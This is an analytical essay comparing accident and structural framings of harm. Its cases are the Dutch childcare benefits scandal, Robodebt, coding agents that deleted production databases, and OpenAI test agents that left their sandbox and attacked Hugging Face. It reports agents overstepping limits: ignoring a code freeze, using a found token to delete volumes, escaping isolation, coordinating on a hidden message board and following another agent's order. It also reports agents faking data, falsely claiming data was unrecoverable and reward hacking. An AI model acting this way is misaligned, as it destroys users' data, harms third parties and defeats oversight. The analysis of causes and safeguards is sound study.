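*The AI Risk Spectrum* partly addresses Krueger's complaint by separating accidents from "indifference", in which a company keeps selling a product it knows is harmful. Its examples include Ford's decision to sell the Pinto despite knowing that the fuel tank could explode. Telling the two classes apart requires checking what the organisation knew. The paper lists the Challenger disaster as an accident and attributes it to a missing O-ring seal, but the seals were present and their erosion was a known hazard. Vaughan's explanation of the disaster, normalization of deviance, falls between the two classes because it involves a known hazard but does not depend on anyone knowingly accepting harm.

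Another of its accidents is the damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer. These chemicals worked as intended in refrigerators and fire extinguishers, so no component failed. No single manufacturer could have ended the damage by withdrawing its own products, so the harm was structural by the one-agent test. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the remedy, the Montreal Protocol, as evidence that countries can act together on harms of this kind.

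How much structural harm AI has already done also depends on the definition. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools made for AI agents, describes the structural risks of agents as mostly theoretical so far. By structural risks it means the large-scale replacement of human operators by imperfect agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which uses the classes misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, finds that general-purpose AI is already affecting labour markets and the supply of information. These findings are compatible, because AI can affect labour markets without agents replacing people on a large scale, and neither is evidence of a structural catastrophe.

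In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, including Krueger, present the threat model that departs furthest from the accident framing. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill these roles better and more cheaply, those institutions will have less reason to respond to people. Each replacement may make sense to whoever chooses it, and anyone who refuses to replace people may lose to a competitor who does. Humanity could permanently lose control of its future without a malfunction, a malicious actor or a sudden seizure of power by machines.

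Judged by the four questions, the accident framing explains almost nothing about this scenario. Every system may meet its specification, and better systems would bring the harm sooner because they would be more attractive substitutes for people. The hazard is known, since researchers have published it. The question of authority is harder to answer, because voters and governments can intervene at the start, but if the argument is right, their power to do so will shrink as institutions come to need people less.

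The argument is still a forecast, and its weakest assumption is that people will not use their power while they have it. Citizens can vote for taxes on automated production or for laws that reserve certain decisions for humans, and they may do so long before they lose the ability. Numerical estimates do not yet settle much. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites a chance of about one in three that human wages will fall below subsistence level within 20 years, but the figure depends on economic models of a kind of automation nobody has observed.

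If the forecast is even partly right, Shah and colleagues' plan has a limit. If a laboratory prevented every misuse of its models and aligned each of them perfectly with its user's wishes, employers would have one less reason to keep people in the jobs that give them influence.

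## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and ordered many of them to repay more than they could afford. People often cite the scandal as an example of harm done by an algorithm because, from 2013, a self-learning model helped choose which applications the authority's staff would check. But the law, the authority's policies and the courts determined how a check could affect a family. The case is similar to that of the invented health insurer, where a misread code led to a refused treatment because of the insurer's rules.

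The Dutch government reimburses between a third and 96 percent of a family's childcare costs, with the poorest families receiving the highest percentage. It pays in advance, using parents' own estimate of their income, and corrects the amount later. In 2013, news broke that a Bulgarian gang had collected other benefits using false addresses, and politicians demanded tougher action. According to *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), the report of an inquiry by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the tax authority received €25 million for extra checks. In return, it had to cut unjustified benefit payments by that amount every year.

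### How the tax authority chose families

*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes the model. The model compared each application with earlier ones known to be correct or incorrect, and used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare centre, to produce a risk score between 0 and 1. Staff then checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, but could not see which indicators had raised a score. During a check, the tax authority could hold back payment and ask the parents for evidence.

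One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. The regulator found records of its use from March 2016 to October 2018, although the tax authority said it had used the indicator since 2013. Being foreign raised an applicant's score but could not produce a high score by itself. The model treated Dutch citizens with a second nationality as Dutch, contrary to some press reports that dual nationality was an indicator. The law makes a foreigner's right to the benefit depend on lawful residence, which the model did not consider. The regulator ruled that this use of nationality was unnecessary and discriminatory. By then the tax authority had dropped the indicator because it found, when retraining the model, that the indicator no longer helped to predict errors.

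The tax authority also investigated families in groups, separately from the model. In 2013 it set up a team to catch people who organised fraud, for example through childcare agencies. If the team suspected an agency, staff could stop benefits for all the parents who used it before examining any of them individually. Senior officials described such groups as 80 percent wrong and 20 percent good, but the Tweede Kamer inquiry found no figures to support this ratio. In one case, staff treated the parents as suspects even though investigators had concluded that the agency was not committing fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that an alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians led to an investigation of all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality.

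### What a small mistake cost

Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves. If they had not paid their full share or a signature was missing, the tax authority took back the whole year's benefit, which most families had already spent on childcare.

Suppose a poor family's childcare costs €12,000 a year. The government pays 96 percent, or €11,520, and the parents pay €380 of the remaining €480. Under a proportional rule, they would be entitled to 96 percent of the €11,900 that the childcare centre actually received:

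0.96 × €11,900 = €11,424

They would therefore repay €96. Under the tax authority's "all-or-nothing" approach, they had to repay €11,520, 120 times as much. A rich family that made the same mistake would owe only about €4,000, because the benefit had covered a third of its costs.

The law did not require this approach. In 2009 the state's lawyer advised the tax authority to assess each case individually and saw room for proportional repayment, though he thought the strict approach could be defended in court. The tax authority chose the strict approach, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld it. Officials then told their minister that the law required it. The court abandoned the approach in October 2019.

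Lawmakers had also left out a hardship clause, which would have let officials make exceptions in distressing cases. The Council of State, which also advises on bills, had recommended one in 2004, but the cabinet wanted the benefits system to work like a machine. Van Nispen (2024), who chaired a second parliamentary enquiry, also blamed lawmakers for not clarifying an article of the law that contributed to the all-or-nothing approach.

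Parents in debt could normally ask for a repayment plan they could afford. If officials decided they had acted with intent or gross negligence, they lost this option and had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments, or €480 a month in the example above. If they fell behind, the tax authority could seize their car or force the sale of their home. Between 2012 and 2019, it applied the "intent or gross negligence" label to 25,000 to 35,000 people. A later review of a sample found 94 percent of the labels unjustified by current standards, in some cases because nobody had properly recorded a reason.

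A 2016 memo proposed giving the label to everyone who owed more than €3,000, without any check, to clear a backlog of 7,000 requests. Amnesty International describes this as the tax authority's practice, but the inquiry could not establish whether anyone acted on the memo.

Parents had little chance of correcting a wrong decision. Officials often would not tell them which document was missing. Objections took a long time, and the reviewers were not independent of the officials who had made the original decision. When parents went to court, judges accepted the all-or-nothing approach.

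### Warnings, resignations and compensation

In August 2013, civil servants at the social affairs ministry warned that full repayment was a very heavy penalty for parents who did not know the rules. The social affairs ministry set the conditions for the benefit, while the finance ministry ran the tax authority. Two successive junior finance ministers had doubts about the all-or-nothing approach, but neither pushed through a change. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families, and for nearly two years ministers regarded their case as isolated.

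The Tweede Kamer inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the government, parliament and the courts had all failed these families. The cabinet resigned the following month. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) fined the finance minister €2.75 million for three unlawful uses of nationality data. The regulator imposed a further fine of €3.7 million in 2022 over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters.

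The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 of them had received payment. Amnesty International reported that the complicated procedure would make some parents wait for years. *Erfenis van onrecht* (Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen, 2025) examines the lasting effects on children whom the authorities had taken from affected families and placed in care. In May 2026, NL Times reported that a commission had called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

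### What a perfect model would have prevented

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 applications contain a small mistake, and staff have time to check 100. A poor model sends them 30 applications with mistakes and 70 without. Thirty families lose a year's benefit, and the other 70 have to wait for their money while they prove they did nothing wrong. A perfect model sends staff all 100 applications with mistakes. No family with a correct application has to wait, but 100 families lose a year's benefit instead of 30.

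If the penalty had stayed the same, a more accurate model would therefore have made the worst harm more common, because it would have found more of the people who made mistakes. With proportional repayment, even the poor model would have left few families with large debts.

| Harm | Where it came from | Would a perfect score have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Delays and demands for evidence despite a correct application | The model | Yes |
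| More checks on foreign applicants | The nationality indicator | Not if they made more mistakes, for instance because the forms were in Dutch |
| Loss of benefits for all of an agency's customers | Group investigations | No, because the scores did not select these families |
| Repayment of a whole year's benefit after a small mistake | The all-or-nothing approach | No, it would have exposed more mistakes |
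| No affordable repayment plan | The label of intent or gross negligence | No |

The calculation probably understates the value of accuracy, because it assumes that families with correct applications could clear their names. Many could not get a fair hearing, and a perfect model would have spared them the ordeal. A model that distinguished deliberate fraud from mistakes would have protected far more families. But the tax authority would have needed reliable examples of deliberate fraud to train it, and nearly all of its own labels of intent were unjustified.

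It is unclear how many victims the model selected. A tax authority employee told Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that the model scored a month's applications together and passed the 100 highest-scoring ones to staff. At that rate, it would have selected about 8,400 applications from 2013 to 2019, far fewer than the 42,000 parents who had come forward by mid-2021. However, the tax authority said that it checked, in principle, every application scoring above 0.8, which would put no upper limit on the number selected. Amnesty International calls the model a "small but important" part of the scandal. The parliamentary inquiry covered the model only briefly, but this is weak evidence that the model did little harm, because parliament had excluded risk profiles from the inquiry's remit.

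The structural framing explains most of the scandal. Officials applied the all-or-nothing approach as policy, people had given written warnings, and better scores from the model would not have changed the penalty. Courts and ministers could have stopped the harm, but parents could not. In December 2019 the government introduced a fairly simple remedy, proportional repayment, which ended the all-or-nothing approach without requiring any improvement to the model.

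### Robodebt's false debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, demanded money that many people did not owe. Their welfare payments depended on their income in each fortnight, but the tax office supplied annual figures. The government's software divided the annual income evenly across the year and treated the average as the person's actual income in each fortnight.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or A$26,000 in total, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other half. Dividing A$26,000 by 26 gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden A$1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefits. The resulting debt is false, even though the arithmetic is correct, because the person earned nothing in those fortnights.

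People who received these demands had to disprove them, sometimes with payslips several years old. The royal commission's 2023 report called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". It also found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way was unlawful. When a court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.7 billion, claimed from some 430,000 people.

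A better component would have helped more in Australia than in the Netherlands. Accurate fortnightly income figures would have eliminated the false debts, whereas many Dutch parents had made the mistakes for which they lost their benefits. Staff could have obtained those figures by contacting employers or examining payslips, but the Australian government had automated the process to save money, and the savings depended on skipping that work.

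### Systems that do not work

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that many critics of AI assume, as the companies selling it do, that it works. People can debate whether a fraud detector is fair or explains its decisions without asking whether it detects fraud. If it does not, there is no benefit to weigh against the harm. One of their examples is MIDAS, a Michigan system that falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud.

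The paper draws on a public collection of more than 800 cases. Raji and colleagues selected 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed, and grouped the failures into four kinds. Both benefit scandals have features that fit, some more loosely than others:

| Kind of failure | What it includes | The Dutch case | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Predictions that have no scientific basis, or for which adequate data do not exist | Identifying deliberate fraud from records of mistakes | Working out fortnightly income from an annual total |
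| Engineering failures | Unsuitable design, poor implementation, missing safety features | Nationality as an indicator, no effective appeal | Averaging, no check before a demand went out |
| Failures after deployment | Changed conditions, deliberate attacks, unplanned uses | Nationality stopped helping to predict mistakes | None obvious, since averaging was wrong from the start |
| Communication failures | False or misleading claims about a system | In 2017 the tax authority wrongly denied selecting people by nationality | The government presented estimates as debts |

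The argument fits Robodebt well. Anyone could have tested the scheme by comparing a few hundred averaged incomes with real payslips. The government would have found the result harder to dismiss than a complaint about unfairness, because it would have shown that many of the debts did not exist.

It fits the Dutch case less well, since the model could have been good at finding mistakes and still have led families into ruin. The paper's method partly explains this. Raji and colleagues focused on how the technology contributed to each failure and set aside "meta" failures, in which the surrounding conditions cause harm through the technology. The all-or-nothing approach is one such condition.

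Even so, the paper looks beyond software and counts the lack of a working appeals process as a missing safety feature, and therefore as an engineering failure. Its example is a formula that Idaho used to limit support for people with disabilities. The state had built the formula on corrupt data. Better data would have improved the formula but not the appeals process, where reviewers said that they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the results.

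Critics should still ask whether a system works before they debate its other merits. An honest answer in Australia would have given the government reason to stop. But if the Dutch system had been found to work, officials might have checked more families while still taking away a year's benefit for a missing signature.

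## Coding agents that deleted production data

The Dutch model only scored applications, and officials decided how to act on the scores. A coding agent, an AI system that writes software and runs commands, can destroy data before anyone has reviewed its commands. Two customers of software services have described agents deleting their production data, the live records that a business or its app depends on. Amazon disputes reports that its AI tools caused outages.

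### Replit's agent and the code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was testing Replit, a service that builds apps from instructions in plain language, to make an app for SaaStr, his online community for people in the software business. According to SaaStr, Replit's agent deleted a database of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies after nine days of work. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software, and had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters.

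heise online's *Artificial intelligence* describes screenshots Lemkin published of the agent's explanation. The agent wrote that it had "panicked" because the database appeared empty, and had run a command called db:push without permission. Commands with that name usually change a database's structure to match the program's code, and they can discard data. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the database, but he did. Its account of panicking may also be wrong, because the same model wrote it after the event in answer to his questions.

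The agent could reach the live data because Replit used a single database for previews, tests and the finished app. SaaStr asks whether this was "our fault" and says it never imagined this setup. It also says Replit had no way to enforce a code freeze, so the freeze was only a request to the agent.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. NDTV reports that he promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Replit began separating test databases from live ones and building a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. According to TechTarget, Masad also said the agent had lacked the right internal documents, and Replit gave it access to instructions for restoring data.

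In its current documentation, Replit says the agent cannot modify the production database and reads only a copy of it. The agent can still change the structure of the test database, and those changes reach the production database when the user publishes the app. Replit flags any change that could remove data and waits for approval. A user who approves such a change carelessly can still lose data, but the agent cannot delete it alone.

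The damage was smaller than the headlines suggested. Lemkin described the app as a demonstration, and The Stack dismissed the affair as a social media storm. But the entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), refers to permanent data loss.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings and customer records. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using an agent for a routine task in staging, the company's test environment. The agent ran in Cursor, a programming tool, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

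Crane recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent hit a login credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume (a unit of storage) at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It searched for an access token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. It then sent a single command through Railway's application programming interface (API), which programs use to control the service. Nine seconds later, the production database and the backups in the same volume were gone. The agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

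The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. The newest backup Crane could use was three months old, so he spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Crane had created the token to manage web domains, and says Railway never warned him that the token could also delete volumes. He complains that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but Crane's covered his whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the setup process did not make this choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access.

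The two men partly mean different limits. Railway's narrower tokens restricted where a program could act, but Crane also wanted to restrict what it could do. A token confined to staging would have protected the live data. But a program that manages the live site's domains needs access to the live project, and only a limit on its actions would stop it from deleting the data there.

Railway's dashboard already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to the API. The company's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) says this prevents an "overeager agent" from erasing data with one request. Abdelwahab says the company also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the old deletion process had made the customer's backups look unavailable. Crane wrote his post before the recovery, when he believed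 three months of records were lost. Tom's Hardware noted at the time of the recovery that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a similar statement.

Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through a newer Railway service with a fixed set of tools, and says this makes it impossible for them to "go rogue". Whether that is true depends on what the tools can do. In a single unverified complaint on Railway's support forum, *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, johanstivenrengifo reports that Railway's built-in agent, when asked to analyse a connection error, deleted the database and set up an empty one. Abdelwahab says the built-in agent now holds every destructive operation for the user to review.

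### Amazon's disputed outages

The evidence from Amazon is harder to judge because it comes mainly from unnamed employees, internal documents and the company's denials. The first dispute is about a service outage rather than lost data, and it involves Kiro, a coding agent made by Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing business. In December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro make changes to Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend. The Financial Times, as quoted in Slashdot's *Was an Amazon Service Taken Down By Its AI Coding Bot?*, reported that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the service for 13 hours.

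Amazon blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the interruption affected one of its 39 regions. It told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". According to passages of the newspaper's article posted on Hacker News, employees said that AI tools received the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that these changes had not required a second person's approval, although changes normally do. Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

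Amazon and the employees therefore agree that access was part of the problem. The company argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same interruption. The permissions would have allowed that, but an engineer who had them might be much less likely to delete a whole environment. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence of more frequent mistakes with AI tools, The Decoder reports, but its public statement includes no error rates that would let anyone check.

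The second dispute concerns Amazon's shopping website. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four severe incidents in one week in March 2026, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. A briefing note quoted in Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the features of recent incidents and described safeguards for new uses of AI as "not yet fully established". Roytburg reports that someone deleted a reference to AI-assisted changes from the document before the meeting it was prepared for.

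Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool took from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. The company updated its guidance. It denies introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI, although Roytburg cites an internal note with a promise of "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

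If Amazon's account is right, restricting the AI tool's permissions would not have prevented the incident, because the engineer made the change. Amazon needed a limit on how much of the website one engineer's mistake could affect.

### Disobedience and authority

Both agents wrote what read like confessions, which is partly why disobedience is the obvious explanation for the two deletions. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* presents one of them as disobedience in its title. Crane quotes the agent's confession at length but gives most of the blame to Cursor and Railway. He was already paying for what he considered the best model available, so he could not have followed the usual advice to use a better one, and he had given it explicit safety rules. In his view, rules in a prompt are advice, and the systems that carry out an agent's commands have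 to enforce the limits.

Replit's agent clearly broke its instructions. The PocketOS agent broke a rule against guessing, but the other rule it quoted prohibited destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the agent violated the purpose of that rule more clearly than its wording. Nobody can list every dangerous action in a prompt, but permissions can allow the few actions an agent may take and block the rest.

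The other explanation is that somebody gave the agents authority to destroy data. Railway's API worked as designed when it accepted a valid token. The hazard was also foreseeable. Railway's 48-hour delay on dashboard deletions shows that it expected people to delete things by mistake, and Replit's deletion had made news nine months earlier. Crane lists previous complaints about Cursor, including one from a user who typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", after which the agent acknowledged the order and then ran more commands. One engineer at Amazon called the Kiro outage "entirely foreseeable", according to LeadDev.

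Both explanations identify a necessary cause, since the data would have survived if the agent had obeyed its instructions or had lacked access to it. The practical question is which cause a company can change more reliably.

Engineers have four standard protections against mistaken deletion, and each involves a decision about authority:

| Protection | What someone has to decide | Where it was missing | What it costs |
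|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege, which gives a program only the permissions its task needs | Which actions the program can take | PocketOS's domain token could delete volumes | Time to set permissions and keep them current |
| Separate test and live systems | Which data an experiment can reach | Replit used one database for both | An extra step before changes go live |
| Confirmation of irreversible actions | Who can make a deletion final | Railway's API deleted volumes at once | Delays for legitimate automated work |
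| Independent backups | Who can destroy the last copy | PocketOS's regular backups were in the volume they protected | More storage, and practice at restoring data |

A confirmation step protects data only if the agent cannot complete it itself. Crane suggests requiring approval by text message or email, outside the agent's reach. Backups also need to be kept separate from the data, or one command can destroy both, which is a common-cause failure.

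### Error rates and permissions

A calculation with invented figures shows how a better model compares with narrower permissions. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a year, and one action in 10,000 wrongly deletes important data. Another 200 actions are deletions the company wants.

| Arrangement | Wrongful deletions in 100,000 actions | Wrongful deletions in 1,000,000 actions | Wanted deletions blocked |
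|---|---|---|---|
| Full authority, current model | 10 | 100 | None |
| Full authority, model ten times better | 1 | 10 | None |
| No permission to delete | 0 | 0 | 200, rising to 2,000 |

The better model prevents nine deletions a year, which is a large improvement. But if its success persuades the company to use agents ten times as much, the company is back to ten deletions a year. Even before that growth, an average of one a year does not mean exactly one every year. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is

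1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000 ≈ 63 percent

Removing the permission keeps wrongful deletions at zero however much use grows, but staff must then carry out the wanted deletions. At five minutes each, 200 deletions a year take about 17 hours. If use grows tenfold, they will take about 167 hours, and managers will be tempted to restore the permission.

A company could instead let agents request deletions and have a person approve them. If that person catches nine out of ten wrongful requests, one wrongful deletion gets through each year with the current model and about one every ten years with the better model. After tenfold growth, the better model's rate rises to one a year. Human approval and the better model together reduce deletions this much only if the person stays alert, which becomes harder when 200 of 201 requests are sound. An approver who misses the wrongful one may also take the blame,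 as Uber's operator did in Tempe.

The zero in the table is correct only if the company has actually removed the permission. Nobody at PocketOS had meant to let the agent delete volumes, but it found a token that allowed it to. A company therefore has to account for every credential an agent can reach, including forgotten ones in old files. It also has to consider other ways an agent could destroy data, such as overwriting a record it cannot delete. The command that Replit's agent ran, for example, was ostensibly for updating a database.

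### When "autonomous" ends the explanation

*The Accountability Vacuum*, an article that appeared on AIhub in July 2026, argues that describing AI agents as autonomous helps people avoid responsibility. It distinguishes functional independence, the ability to work without step-by-step direction, from moral agency, the capacity to be answerable for one's actions. The article argues that people who mistake functional independence for moral agency can pass responsibility to the software.

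An explanation that stops at "autonomous behaviour" is therefore incomplete. At PocketOS, it would cover the agent's decision to delete the volume but not who gave the token access to the whole account, who left it in a file or why Railway's API allowed no time to undo a deletion. Answering those questions identifies people and companies that can make changes.

*The Accountability Vacuum* also claims that the myth of autonomy hides the human work behind AI systems while exposing the workers to liability, and that ethical rules for individual models cannot govern the behaviour of many connected agents. The PocketOS case involved only one agent, but it shows part of the difficulty. Anthropic supplied the model, Cursor the programming tool, Railway the API and PocketOS the token, so inspecting the model alone would have missed the other three parts.

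However, the companies in these cases rarely used autonomy as an excuse. Masad accepted that Replit should have made the deletion impossible. Amazon said the Kiro outage was "not an AI autonomy issue" and blamed a user. That explanation can also be incomplete, because it leaves out who set the engineer's permissions and why nobody had to review the change. The law may also leave less of a vacuum than the article's title suggests. Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that a California statute prevents defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the alleged harm autonomously.

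The best reply to *The Accountability Vacuum* is that a model which ignores clear instructions is defective, whoever gave it access. Agents need some power to cause damage in order to do most useful work. Permissions are also too crude for many tasks. They can stop an agent from deleting customer records, but they cannot ensure that an agent assigned to correct those records makes the right corrections. For that, the user depends on the model following instructions.

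Restricting the agent's permission to delete would not have prevented all the harm in Lemkin's case. He said that the agent had invented data and test results to hide faults in its work. It also falsely claimed that the database could not be restored, which could have led him to abandon data he was able to recover. He later told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged the claim. Users can learn to do that, but an agent saves them much less work if they have to check everything it says.

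Blaming these failures on access alone would excuse the model's developer, much as talk of autonomy can excuse the company that granted the access. Replit addressed both causes by cutting the agent's access to live data and giving it the instructions it had lacked. But SaaStr doubted that the new planning mode would enforce a code freeze. If a service cannot enforce one, a user who tells an agent to stop changing the code has to rely on the agent to follow the instruction.

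## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents left the isolated environment where the company was testing them and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it. OpenAI has since explained the event both as a rare coincidence and as a result of how it trained, tested and monitored its models.

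OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to attack a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, because they would have hidden what the models could do. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5 percent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

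OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. But *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents copied private code and obtained credentials for Hugging Face's internal systems. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be linked to such tests.

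### From the first signs to detection

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent first left a stray file on a shared internal service on 20 April. The first message to other agents followed in May.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; around this time, an internal team notices such access and the message board |
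| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the shared service |
| 27 June | An alert leads security staff to an ExploitGym run and its message board; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents takes the service down, and OpenAI opens a security investigation |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
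| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down the evaluation |

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. It connected the attack to its agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

### A coincidence or a set of lasting conditions

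On 26 August, OpenAI published its technical report and a shorter post. In the technical report, it calls the event "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events" and names three: impossible tasks in ExploitGym, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages that drew agents away from their assigned tasks. This is close to the accident framing. In July, a spokesperson had similarly described the incident to Fortune (2026) as "unprecedented".

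The technical report and OpenAI's post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), also describe conditions that had lasted for weeks or months. Training had rewarded models for cheating, and OpenAI had not applied its monitors to these evaluations. An internal team had seen warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. The technical report says that, with hindsight, early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the post says they "should have".

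OpenAI's own evidence makes each of the three supposedly rare conditions look fairly ordinary:

| Condition | What OpenAI also reports |
|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | No model had ever solved 22 percent of ExploitGym's tasks, and some training tasks were impossible too |
| Long persistence | OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, to find the limits of their ability |
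| Messages between agents | Agents had been leaving one another messages since May |

The combination had also occurred before, in May, when agents in training runs faced tasks they could not complete, looked for ways around the obstacle, left messages and reached the internet. One of them used somebody else's exposed credential to search Hugging Face for a missing file. The July incident differed in its scale and in that the agents broke into another company's systems.

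Rarity would not show which framing fits, since Perrow's system accidents are also rare combinations of small failures. These three events were also connected, whereas "confluence" suggests that separate events happened to coincide. An agent with an impossible task keeps working because it never finishes, and the longer it works, the more likely it is to find other agents' messages.

### Unsolved tasks and the message board

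OpenAI's figures show how strong one of those connections was. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, yet those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. For every 100 tasks they discussed, 93 came from the 198 unsolved ones and 7 from the other 700. The agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as any other:

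(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

The difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance, and it suggests that the message board would have been much less active if OpenAI had removed the unsolved tasks. This somewhat supports the accident framing, because a benchmark with impossible tasks is a faulty part that somebody could repair.

The ratio does not show whether the tasks' impossibility mattered in itself or only because agents spent more time on them. OpenAI found that agents used the message board more often when it let them reason for longer. A very hard but solvable task might have had much the same effect.

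Having an unsolved task also wasn't enough to make an agent use the message board. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If it launched 20,000 and spread the tasks evenly among them, about 4,400 had an unsolved task. Even if all 1,200 agents on the message board were among those, nearly three-quarters of the agents with an unsolved task never used it.

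Unsolved tasks are also different from impossible ones. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the targets cannot be exploited through the specified weakness, or roughly 270 to 360 tasks if the estimate applies evenly. Models had produced correct answers for all but 198 tasks. Either the estimate is too high, or models had already passed some tasks in a way the test was not meant to allow. The second is possible because OpenAI's version of the test checked only the answer, not how the agent found it.

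Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that were active on the message board around the time of the attack and found that more than 90 percent soon joined in. These agents had already strayed from their tasks, so they were not typical of the model. Some others refused and left. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm Hugging Face's real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Nobody at OpenAI had authorised any agent to approve an attack, but the first agent had not learned to reject an order from a stranger.

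### What training had rewarded

An impossible task explains why an agent got stuck, but not why it attacked another company instead of reporting failure. OpenAI's main explanation is reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward or a passing score in a way its designers did not intend. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's attempts at a task and adjust the model to do more of whatever scored well, including any tricks the scoring failed to catch.

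OpenAI found examples in the training of the models involved. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and received a high reward. Another had to set the time shown on a social media post, but its tools couldn't do this. It gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time, which also earned a reward. This kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, as did the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents.

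A rising trend within one training run does not prove that the rewards caused it, since the model was also becoming more capable. A better test is to reward cheating deliberately and see what else changes. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of an October 2026 Fortune article, describes such a test by Anthropic. After Anthropic repeatedly rewarded a model for using known loopholes, the model was more likely to break rules in new simulations. In a cybersecurity exercise, it reportedly attacked systems outside its assignment to get the correct answers. This result makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible, although Anthropic rewarded the loopholes knowingly, while OpenAI was trying to close them.

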